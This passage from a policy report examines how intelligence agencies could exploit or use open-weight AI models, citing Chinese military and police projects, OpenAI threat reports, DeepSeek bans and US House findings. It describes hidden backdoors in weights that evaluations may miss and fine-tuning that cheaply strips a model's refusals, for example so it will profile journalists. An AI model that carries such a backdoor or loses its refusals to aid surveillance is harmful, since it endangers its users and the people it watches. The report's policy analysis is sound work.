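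The number could still be out of date or belong to someone with the same name. The agency could often find it faster with a search engine, since the model most likely learned it from a public page. The model is more useful if that page has disappeared. A person can ask a website to delete an address, and a host can add a filter that stops its chatbot from repeating it, but nobody can remove the address from weights that people have already downloaded.

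### What the weights add, and what they lack

Almost every method described here either needs the full weights or works better with them.

| What an outsider wants to do | With the weights | Through a typical API |
|---|---|---|
| Find the exact probability of a chosen text | Takes one pass through the model | The host often hides or restricts the probabilities |
| Leave out or change the chat markers | Possible | The host adds the markers |
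| Make millions of attempts | Limited only by hardware, and the developer sees none of them | The host charges for them and can block suspicious patterns |
| Get around refusals | Further training can remove them | The host's filters stay in place |
| Compare two versions directly | Possible if the developer published both | Only the answers can be compared |
| Try again with better methods in five years | Possible | The host may have withdrawn the model |

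The last row probably matters most to an intelligence agency, which can wait. Agencies have long stored encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and a few terabytes of weights are easier to store. Cooper and colleagues' results also suggest that today's figures are too low, because they deliberately set a strict threshold and kept extracting more text as they lengthened the prompts.

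However long an agency waits, it won't find things that were never in the training data. A normal release doesn't contain:

- logs of who used the model, when or from where
- customer lists, account details or payment records
- the complete training data or the code that processed it
- the developer's internal emails, contracts or research plans
- passwords for the developer's servers, unless someone carelessly left them in the training text

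Chat logs stay with the company that hosted the conversation. An American agency that wanted to find out which foreign ministries pay for DeepSeek's API would have to get into DeepSeek's systems or intercept its traffic, and the weights on Hugging Face would not help with either.

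## What do intelligence agencies gain by using open weights as their own tools?

An intelligence agency that downloads open weights can cheaply process large amounts of text on its own machines, without showing a company or another government what it is reading. Agencies that can't train a model or get one from a domestic developer gain the most. The best-documented interest comes from China's army and police, though most of the public evidence shows what they want or are testing rather than what they rely on.

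### What analysts use the models for

Agencies collect far more text than their staff can read. Suppose an agency intercepts a million messages a day, of which 100 matter. If a model finds 90% of the important ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, analysts would have about 10,000 messages to read instead of a million, though only 90 of those would matter. At 500 tokens a message, the model would have to process about 5,800 tokens a second, which a small model could manage on one good server.

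These numbers are invented, and agencies don't publish real ones. The public examples mostly involve news and social media posts, not intercepted messages. Remler describes a leaked dataset from a server linked to the Chinese company Baidu. It contained prompts used to make models sort content into 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring services". Military, social and political content had the highest priority. It is unclear whether those models were open-weight.

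Translation and summarising often go together. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) describes a patent application from a research centre of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, for a model that turns English-language websites into short news briefs in Chinese. The application refers to several open models, including Llama and Qwen. In April 2025 a buyer in the PLA or the defence industry asked for machine translation, software to read text in images, and a large model to answer questions and write reports. The buyer also wanted human translators for precise work.

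A model can help link records about a person by extracting names, dates and places from messy text and putting them in a standard form that ordinary database software can match. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a ChatGPT user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for such a system. The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk. The user asked only for help with the proposal, so OpenAI could not tell whether anyone built the system or which model it would use.

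Documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with military and intelligence clients, show a more direct link to an open model. According to Remler, they describe a system powered by DeepSeek that builds psychological profiles for influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

Agencies may use open-weight models most often for routine work such as drafting reports. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found that Chinese police were testing DeepSeek for analysing surveillance video and combining case data, but mostly used it to draft documents and do other basic tasks.

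A model's mistakes can do more harm in intelligence work than in most office work. If it invents a name while summarising an intercepted message, officers may investigate the wrong person. Training can also give a model a political bias. Researchers at a Chinese police university worried that ChatGPT would bring Western values into intelligence work, while Haver points out that a model trained to follow the Communist Party's line could make Chinese analysis less objective. For example, an agency that asks such a model how Taiwanese voters feel about unification may get the answer its government prefers.

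### Adapting a model to secret material

An agency with the weights can fine-tune them on secret documents that it could hardly send to a foreign host. Haver gives the fullest public description of such a plan. It draws on a patent that a research institute of Norinco, a state-owned Chinese arms maker, applied for in October 2024 and received in May 2025.

The institute starts from a military model based on ChatGLM, an open model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Tsinghua University. It gathers public material, reports from human sources, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons. It turns these into nine datasets, from which it prepares examples of the work it wants the model to do. Military specialists check the examples before the institute fine-tunes the model on them.

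Fine-tuning can't keep the model current with each day's events, so the institute also maintains a searchable store of recent intelligence, which helps supply the text for each request. An analyst fills in a template with five parts: the model's role, the instruction, the background, the data and the kind of output wanted. For example, the template for finding information might ask for a report on one region, with sources, times, places and a summary of the main events.

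The plan's human-source data includes the relationships between spies and their contacts, so anyone who stole a copy of the finished model might be able to extract informants' names from it.

ChatBIT, the best-known military adaptation of an open model, was a simpler project. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on how they built it from an early version of Meta's Llama, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). They wanted it to analyse intelligence from public sources and help commanders make decisions.

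The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that the researchers fine-tuned a model of 13 billion weights on 100,000 military dialogues. If each dialogue was 500 tokens long, that is 50 million tokens, whereas Meta trained its early models of this size on 1 to 2 trillion. The computation needed for training rises in proportion to the number of tokens, so one pass through the dialogues would have taken at most a 20,000th of the computation Meta had already done. Meta had therefore paid for nearly all the computing, though the researchers still had to collect the dialogues.

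ChatBIT probably wasn't very good. Its creators argued for a specialised model partly on the grounds that the language models of the time made up too much to be used directly in public-source intelligence. They published performance figures, but TechRadar's *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications* notes that they disclosed neither detailed test procedures nor any use in the field.

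Meta said that military use broke its terms but had little power to enforce them. Within days of the first news reports about ChatBIT, Meta was letting American military contractors use Llama (Fortune, 2024), though this permission mattered only to users who cared about the licence.

### Plans, purchases and working systems

The PLA's interest has since shifted towards Chinese models, especially DeepSeek. Haver found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records from the PLA and the defence industry by late May 2025, although some referred to the same documents. None of the records showed whether the PLA was using DeepSeek for intelligence.

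Among hundreds of apparent references to generative AI of all kinds, Haver found only three likely attempts to buy it for intelligence work and another fifteen plausible ones. One of the three was a system to watch the internet for early signs of disease outbreaks.

Other counts are lower. The Taipei Times reports that Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. On a procurement platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day, Cheung and Lau found dozens of documents over six months that explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek. The most secret purchases presumably never appear there, so a low count is weak evidence of low use.

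Tenders and patents show that somebody wants or has described a product, but not that anybody has built it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which record what the PLA wants. Reuters could not establish whether companies had built all the products in the documents it examined, according to The Jerusalem Post.

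The software company TRS offers somewhat better evidence of real use. In its 2024 annual report, TRS says it based its main model on one from DeepSeek and developed a version for public-source intelligence. It lists "multiple defense departments" and two military universities as customers for that version. TRS has an obvious reason to exaggerate, but a listed company takes some risk if it invents customers. Its whole public-source intelligence business brought in only 25 million yuan, or $3.4 million, that year.

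Newer claims come from a joint investigation by two US House committees, which reported in November 2026. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) says the PLA is "actively using" DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber training. But the procurement records it cites show only that the PLA sought servers able to run these models for a command system. The PLA has also explored using Chinese models on isolated networks to write software and run agents.

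The investigators also reported several visits to Zhipu's Beijing headquarters by people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit, the latest in August. What they discussed is not public. The visits may matter more than the tenders, because nobody needs to visit Zhipu to download its open models. The unit may have wanted technical help, custom training or an unreleased model, though the visits could also have been ordinary sales meetings.

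| Case | Open model | Evidence | Regular use in intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Llama | Research paper | Not shown |
| Norinco institute's intelligence model | ChatGLM | Patent | Not shown |
| PLA command-system servers | DeepSeek and Qwen | Procurement records | Not shown |
| TRS's public-source intelligence model | DeepSeek | The seller's annual report | Claimed by the seller |
| GoLaxy's profiling system | DeepSeek | Leaked company documents | Described in the leak |

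Chinese military researchers have doubts about DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau cite complaints that tests used samples too small to trust and that the V3 model sometimes suggested overly aggressive targets. Some Chinese analysts also worry that the openness of the software around these models could help an enemy manipulate them or cause data leaks. American officials have similar worries about Chinese weights.

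### Who can see what an agency is doing?

A company that hosts a model can read its customers' requests and close their accounts. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) described banned ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users were promoting a tool for monitoring social media. According to their sales material, the tool looked for calls to protest about human rights in China and passed its findings to Chinese authorities. The users claimed that these findings had reached embassies and intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

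One of them had asked ChatGPT to fix code that apparently belonged to the tool. According to the code, Llama 3.1 8B did most of the analysis, running through Ollama. Meta could not see when a copy run this way was in use, and OpenAI learned of the tool only because the programmer asked for help. OpenAI closed the accounts, but it could not see whether anyone was using the tool or switch it off.

A later case shows that a refusal may achieve little. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but later that month the same user asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

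The user's other reports described 300 people in one province working on online influence operations. They also described using AI to monitor and profile people and to translate and write internal documents, preferably with open-weight models on local machines. A monthly report claimed that the province's teams had experimented with DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, and an official writing for superiors may well have exaggerated.

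Hosted providers also sometimes help with work they would rather not support. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users whose vocabulary suggested links to China's police. They asked ChatGPT to design a system to track "key persons" on social media. It gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI banned these accounts too. Users in China already need a VPN, which disguises their location, to reach ChatGPT, so they may open new accounts.

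These reports cover only people who used an American service. An agency that does all its work on downloaded weights never appears in them, so the reports probably understate how much agencies rely on open models. OpenAI says the accounts in its October 2025 study looked like individuals using ChatGPT, not whole institutions adopting it.

An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can hide its work even from the country that released the model. If a foreign interior ministry uses Qwen this way to profile dissidents, neither Beijing nor Washington can see whom it is profiling. Outsiders may notice when an agency floods social media with fake posts, as researchers did with one network that used a Chinese model. But using a model to read and sort other people's messages produces no public output for them to notice.

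When an agency runs an open-weight model itself, oversight falls to its own country's courts, legislature and auditors, if they have the power and inclination to look. Leaks sometimes help, as they did with GoLaxy. Requiring agencies to use hosted models would let an outside company monitor their use, but that company would be reading intelligence requests, possibly under another government's laws. OpenAI can catch surveillance work only because it has the same access to all its other users' conversations.

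### How much does openness add?

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his greatest concern was that authoritarian governments would build models more powerful than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. For this danger, he wrote, it is "irrelevant whether these models are released with open weights". The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the PLA and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

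Open weights seem to add little to what China's central agencies could do without them, because these agencies have excellent alternatives. They can ask a Chinese developer for its models directly. Zhipu already earns most of its money by installing models on customers' own systems. 智东西's *9390万元！智谱拿下大模型大单* (2026), a Chinese trade report, says that these installations brought in 534 million of Zhipu's 724 million yuan in revenue in 2025, or 73.7%. The deals it describes are civilian, but an intelligence agency could buy the same service without Zhipu releasing anything to the public.

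American agencies have similar alternatives. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of closed models for American national-security customers, and said agencies were already using them in classified settings. Remler cites reports that Claude helped with targeting in the 2026 war in Iran, where American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

A contract gives a closed developer some control over how a customer uses its model, but the developer may still not know exactly what the customer does with it. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June 2026 that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike on an Iranian school.

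The argument is much weaker for a small state with no AI industry. Its intelligence agency can't train a competitive model, and a leading developer may not want it as a customer. If it uses an ordinary hosted service, it has to send its intercepted messages to a foreign company, whose government could then learn whom the agency is watching. The agency can avoid this by buying a server and running an open-weight model on it.

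Suppose the agency has ten translators who each translate 2,500 words a day. A small model that generates 1,000 tokens a second across many documents could match their combined daily output of 25,000 words in about half a minute. It would make more mistakes, especially in languages with little training text, so the translators would still have a lot to check. But the agency could search whole archives that nobody had had time to read.

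An agency would not need the strongest model for this. Llama 3.1 8B, the model named in the surveillance tool's code, takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and can run on a single graphics card. If the model refuses to profile a journalist, the agency can train it not to refuse. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

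Even in China, open weights probably help agencies outside the central government. A provincial police team is unlikely to be among the first to get a secret model built for the Ministry of State Security, but it can download Qwen at any time.

How much an agency gains from a release also depends on which models are already available. Llama gave Chinese military researchers a useful base in 2024, when they had fewer good domestic alternatives. Chinese developers now lead in open weights, so another American release would help those researchers much less. A small state's agency benefits from the best model it can run, whichever country released it, and can keep using the weights even if the developer later objects.

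## Should governments restrict the use of foreign open-weight models?

A government has good reason to stop its staff from typing confidential material into a chatbot whose records a foreign power can demand. The case for banning downloaded weights is weaker, because a model running on a machine with no network connection sends nothing abroad. As protection against spying, a ban on weights makes sense mainly if they might contain hidden behaviour, which nobody has publicly confirmed in a major developer's official release. Many existing rules name DeepSeek without distinguishing its chatbot from its downloadable weights.

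### What the existing rules cover

The earliest rules followed the DeepSeek app's sudden popularity in January 2025, and most covered the hosted service. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers that February, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that NASA told its staff not to use DeepSeek with the agency's data or on its devices and networks.

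Virginia's governor banned DeepSeek from state devices and networks on 11 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the ban applies to anyone on a state-run wireless network, not only staff and contractors. That would include a student using their own laptop. But a student who had downloaded the weights at home could run the model in the same building without using the network.

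On 4 February 2025, Australia ordered its government bodies to remove DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services" from their systems and devices. The word "products" seems broad enough to include downloaded weights.

The Czech Republic distinguished much more clearly between DeepSeek's online services and its open models. In July 2025 its cyber agency, NÚKIB, issued a warning about DeepSeek's apps, website and API, and the government banned them from state administration. Operators of important computer systems have to consider such a warning when they assess their risks. But NÚKIB exempted DeepSeek's open models if an organisation runs them locally, can inspect all the source code, and gives them no way to contact the company's servers. Running the models locally without that contact keeps prompts away from DeepSeek, but inspecting the code helps only a little, since it would not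 reveal a backdoor in the weights.

In 2025, US Department of Energy staff were banned from downloading DeepSeek or entering departmental data into it, but two national laboratories ran controlled studies of the model, according to FedScoop's *Department of Energy national labs studied DeepSeek, and ‘positives’ may be approved*. An official said the laboratories had found some useful features, which the department might approve.

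Congress went further for the military in the defence act it passed in December 2025. Section 1532 bars the Defense Department from using AI made by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer, and also covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* adds that the department had 30 days to remove such systems and that its contractors may not use them in their work for the department. The defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and counterintelligence. Section 6604 requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek.

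The law firm Freshfields points out that contractors now need to investigate the origins and ownership of any AI they use. This is simple for DeepSeek's app but much harder for an American-branded product that runs on a Chinese model.

### The order against DeepSeek

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security order dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order would probably cover the Copilot agent that Microsoft was considering building on DeepSeek V4, if Microsoft sold it to a civilian agency. Private companies and individuals may still use these products.

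Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. Counted from the date on the order, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice.

The department's stated reasons mostly concern the hosted service. It says that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to company systems, and that prompts from officials could produce "actionable intelligence". Its only claim about the weights is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and the flaws it cites were in the iPhone app. This evidence justifies a ban on the app, but it is weak support for banning local copies as well.

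Three offices in a civilian agency could each use a foreign model to work on the same draft trade policy. The first pastes the draft into DeepSeek's app, which the order rightly prohibits. The second runs DeepSeek V4 on a disconnected server. The order prohibits this too, although the draft could not have left the building. The third sends the draft to Alibaba through its API for Qwen. Other security rules might prevent this, but the order does not, because it applies only to DeepSeek.

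Congress has been considering bills that differ in scope. The definition in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* covers the DeepSeek application and successor apps or services from High Flyer, so the bill probably wouldn't restrict locally run weights. The No Adversarial AI Act would ban AI models from all "foreign adversary" countries on federal systems. That would stop the third office, but it would also stop agencies from running any Chinese model on a disconnected machine. On 19 October 2026, in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the Act's sponsor, Representative John Moolenaar, still described it as awaiting passage.

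The next defence act could also change the rules. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version by mid-October. In July, *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) noted that the drafts include provisions on how the military buys AI and on adversaries' AI capabilities.

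### The American debate over private companies

In July 2026, the debate expanded from government computers to private ones. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

Officials had already hinted at other penalties. Uren reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply with certain goods without a licence, but it does not stop anyone from downloading those organisations' models. Z.ai was already on the list that month when Hugging Face used the company's GLM 5.2 model to investigate the break-in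 to its own systems.

On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an industry letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). CNAS dates the letter to 27 July. Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity signed it, and Microsoft published a longer list of signatories that includes OpenAI. Huang argued that open models improve security, speed up innovation and "enable sovereignty", meaning that users depend less on a foreign supplier.

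The signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Replit, a coding company that signed, pays less for AI when models compete. Forlini suggests that OpenAI wanted to keep the government from deciding which models companies may sell. These interests don't make the arguments wrong. However, CNAS observes that the letter never mentions China, so it hardly addresses the claim that Chinese weights carry a special risk.

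Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated one. Public debate then seems to have shifted from a general ban towards narrower measures. The October order applied only to civilian agencies, and in November two House committees proposed limits for federal contractors and critical infrastructure.

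### What the House committees found

The committees published their report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. They had announced in April that they would examine both open-weight Chinese models and those that companies use through APIs, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the committees examined where the models come from, how their developers trained them, and how companies acquire them.

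The committees' main company evidence came from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three provided briefings and answered document requests, and the committees reviewed internal records of how companies had evaluated the models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees also held classified briefings and met AI developers, security executives and academics.

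The chairmen accepted that companies have sensible reasons for choosing these models. In their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they mention competitive performance, lower costs and greater customisation.

The first of the report's five findings is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The chairmen explain in the foreword that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". A hotel chain that buys a booking assistant may therefore not know that the assistant runs on Qwen. The finding seems right, and it matters for security whatever one thinks of China. If researchers found a backdoor in a Qwen release tomorrow, many companies would not know whether they were affected.

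The fifth finding, on hidden behaviour, is that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". SilentCall's benchmark scores and CrowdStrike's tests of code for Tibet both support this, but the finding would apply equally to a backdoored American model. Smalley's account of the report mentions no confirmed backdoor. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they have published.

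The chairmen compare Chinese models to the telecoms equipment that small American carriers bought from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They argue that models are worse because nobody can physically unplug a derivative model. One weakness in the comparison is that telecoms equipment carries other people's calls and needs the maker's updates for years, while downloaded weights receive nothing from Alibaba unless the adopter fetches a new version. A company can also keep using the old version if Alibaba cuts it off.

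The report makes twelve recommendations. Those in Smalley's summary include a programme to build American open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Smalley's summary includes no general ban on private use.

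### Reasons other than spying

Much of the House Committee on Homeland Security's report concerns other problems, with separate findings on price competition, distillation of American models and China's effort to make other countries dependent on its AI. Bot Mutiny reports that a September advisory from three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models. If that is true, the victims are American AI companies, not the people who later run the weights. Experts also disagree about how much distillation matters. Uren quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubts that it explains Kimi K3's performance.

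The foreword also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Barring the banks themselves from using DeepSeek would not have stopped the attacker.

These may be good reasons for trade penalties or better cyber defence. A government that cites espionage to justify a ban when it really wants to protect its AI industry will probably choose the wrong measure for both purposes.

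### Which path each measure closes

The proposals look quite different when we ask what they would do to a user's data.

| Measure | Prompts going to a foreign host | Hidden behaviour in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a developer's app and API | Stops them, if people comply | No effect |
| Ban on one developer's weights | No effect | Removes that developer's known models |
| Ban on all weights from certain countries | No effect | Removes more models, but misses disguised copies |
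| Disclosure of where data goes | Helps users who read it | No effect |
| AI bill of materials | No effect | Shows who needs to act if someone finds a problem |
| Testing before use | No effect | May catch known types, but can miss an unknown trigger |
| Blocking outgoing connections | Stops them | Stops an agent from sending data out, but not later leaks from a published fine-tune |

Samm Sacks, quoted in Semafor, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server. This addresses the first path well, and under that standard the second office in the civilian agency could have kept its disconnected copy of DeepSeek. But it doesn't address the second path, because an agent on an American server can still make a hostile tool call that someone trained into its weights.

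Fedasiuk would also base restrictions on where data goes. He wants the Commerce Department to forbid federal contractors, and anyone who handles sensitive government information, from using models that process data on servers in adversary countries or where those countries' authorities can access it. The rule would cover an American app that quietly sends requests to a cloud in China, which a ban on DeepSeek's own app would not. A contractor could still run Qwen on its own hardware. For everyone else, the Federal Trade Commission could require AI services to disclose where they process and store data, though Fedasiuk admits that disclosure "will catch the negligent, not the indifferent".

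His proposals for the weights themselves are less convincing as protection against spying. He suggests that model hubs record where models came from and scan for known signs of poisoning, and that American cloud companies carry only models that reach a minimum score on safety tests, such as tests of how easily people can get round a model's refusals. Those tests measure whether a model will help a criminal. A model could refuse every such request and still contain a backdoor that steals its user's passwords. DeepSeek R1 would fail the tests even if it had never leaked any data. Fedasiuk himself writes that "no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor".

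CNAS also rejects both a ban and inaction. It wants the government to gather evidence about Chinese models so that officials and companies can manage the risks, while the United States acts directly to weaken China's AI developers. More testing would help, but it can cover only a few important releases. A laboratory that tested ten models a week would need more than 300 years to test the 170,000 models derived from Qwen. Weakening the developers would not close either data path for people who have already downloaded the weights.

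One of Amodei's arguments, in the statement that Anthropic published, is that banning American businesses from using open weights would not prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This is a strong argument about misuse, but a weaker one about espionage, because legitimate businesses are the targets.

Amodei prefers tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, from any country. The tests would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks and might catch some hidden behaviour, but SilentCall's backdoors worked in small models, which would probably be exempt. Amodei also says that testing would have to be global and include China. China has reasons to cooperate against biological weapons, but not to help foreigners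 find any backdoors it has put in its own models.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free Chinese ones, so a ban would have helped the company. This makes Amodei's opposition to a ban more credible than the signatories', although mandatory testing could also burden Anthropic's open-weight rivals.

China's government objects to the restrictions in general. After Homeland Security's order became public, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and said China would protect its companies' rights. Semafor reports that Beijing has promised to retaliate against sanctions. The objection is somewhat persuasive for local copies on disconnected machines, where the American government has published little evidence of a threat, but much less so for DeepSeek's hosted service. China also restricts foreign technology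 on similar grounds. In 2023 it stopped critical infrastructure operators from buying chips from the American company Micron.

### Enforcement and derivative models

A government can enforce a rule about its own computers fairly easily, because it owns them. It can block a web address, scan servers for forbidden files and discipline staff. It can also require contractors to certify what they use, and American law allows large penalties for false claims to the government.

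A general ban on weights would be much harder to enforce. The United States banned sales of the Russian antivirus program Kaspersky in 2024, and the ban had some effect because Kaspersky needed to sell licences and send updates. A downloaded model works without a purchased licence or updates. On a 100-megabit home connection, a 16-gigabyte model takes about 21 minutes to download, and then the user can run it offline. The government could order Hugging Face to remove the files, but that would leave the mirrors and the copies people already have.

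Large companies would probably obey a ban because their lawyers would insist on it. A ban could therefore reduce use a lot even if it could not be enforced against individuals. Hobbyists, small start-ups and criminals would be the most likely to ignore it, and of these only the start-ups are likely to hold data that interests an intelligence agency.

A ban also has to define which models count as Chinese. Fedasiuk warns that a broad definition would catch thousands of derivative models whose developers have no connection with China's security services. A narrow definition would be easy to avoid, because someone could fine-tune Qwen for an hour and publish it under a new name. HiddenLayer's fingerprint can recognise DeepSeek R1 by its design, but an inspector needs the model file to use the fingerprint. A customer who sees only a chatbot's answers has to trust the supplier's bill of materials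 to know which model produced them.

The right definition of a foreign model depends on the rule's purpose. If the worry is a backdoor, the rule should include fine-tuned and merged models, since backdoors can survive fine-tuning. It probably needn't include models that another developer distilled from a Chinese one. Inkling, for instance, would be unlikely to pick up a backdoor from Kimi K2.5 if the trigger never appeared in Inkling's training data. If the aim is to reduce dependence on China, a fine-tuned Qwen that an American company can maintain by itself may not be a problem.

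Neither definition would stop a foreign agency from publishing a doctored model through an invented American company. A rule based on nationality could even help the agency, because buyers might check an "American" model less carefully.

### Constitutional objections

An American ban on downloading weights would probably end up in court. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether weights, which people cannot read as they read code, also count as speech. Users could also claim a right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office before they could receive foreign communist propaganda.

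The government would cite the Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025. The Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and it relied heavily on the danger that China could collect data on 170 million American users. That reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's app, but it applies poorly to a disconnected copy of DeepSeek V4, which sends DeepSeek no data. The government would instead have to argue that the model could have hidden behaviour, and a court might want more than a statement that the models "may" contain malware.

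The law that grants the president emergency economic powers exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal courts used that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. Congress could avoid this limit by passing a new law.

Rules for government systems face fewer obstacles, because a government can generally choose what it buys and what runs on its machines. Even Virginia's limit on state wireless networks might survive a court challenge, since in 2023 a federal judge upheld a similar Texas ban on TikTok at public universities.

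### Pushing people towards hosted services

A ban on weights could send more data to China. A small company can't run a model as large as Kimi K3 on an office computer, so it normally pays a host to run it. If American hosts had to stop offering Chinese models, some customers would switch to American models, but others might use the developer's own API, perhaps through an intermediary. Fedasiuk raises the same concern even about security requirements that are only inconvenient.

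Suppose 10,000 American companies use Chinese weights through American hosts, and a ban drives 10% of them to APIs in China. That puts 1,000 companies' prompts within reach of Chinese agencies. In the earlier invented example, a hostile model leaked data from 3 organisations in every 1,000. At that rate, the ban would prevent leaks from at most 30 of the 10,000 companies if the weights contained such a backdoor, and from none if they didn't.

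These numbers are guesses, and the 30 might include a weapons maker whose secrets matter more than everything the other 1,000 companies type. A ban limited to weapons makers would address that risk without restricting other companies. The government could also block the Chinese APIs, which would reduce the 1,000, though intermediaries would make it hard to reach zero. If the government wants less American data in China, it should start with the APIs and leave the American hosts alone.

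## Should a state restrict releases by its own developers?

A state that wanted to spy on foreign AI users would have some reason to stop its developers from publishing weights. Hosting a model gives the developer records of what foreigners type, which its government can demand, and lets the developer cut them off. Publishing the weights gives up both, and also gives rivals whatever they can recover from the weights, but it spreads the state's technology further than paid services alone would.

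### What the releasing state gives up and gets back

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. This brings Alibaba prestige and perhaps some cloud customers. But if Singapore runs the model on its own servers, Beijing can't read the prompts or switch the model off during a dispute.

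China probably gives up fewer records by releasing weights than the United States would, because it has too few chips to serve everyone. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Foreigners who run Chinese weights supply their own hardware. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their products to the published models, which helps them compete with Nvidia.

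Publication may even increase the traffic to a developer's own servers, since it helps Chinese companies win acceptance abroad. Suppose a closed model would attract N foreign users, while an open one would attract M, of whom a share h use the developer's own service. Publication gives the developer more users' records if

h × M > N

If a developer would have 100,000 users by keeping its model closed, and a million people would use the model if it released the weights, releasing them would give it records on more people as long as more than 10% of those users chose its service. At 15%, it would have records on 150,000 people instead of 100,000.

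These numbers are invented, and comparing them means assuming that all users are equally interesting to an intelligence agency. The extra 50,000 users may be students and hobbyists, while the engineering firm in Lyon runs the weights on its own server because its bids are confidential. An agency might prefer the smaller group if that group included the firm.

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the hardware to run them at a dangerous scale and the United States, which has the hardware, already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for Kimi K3 today. It is weaker for small models, and it will weaken for K3 as hardware gets cheaper, because nobody can recall the weights.

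### American policy since 2024

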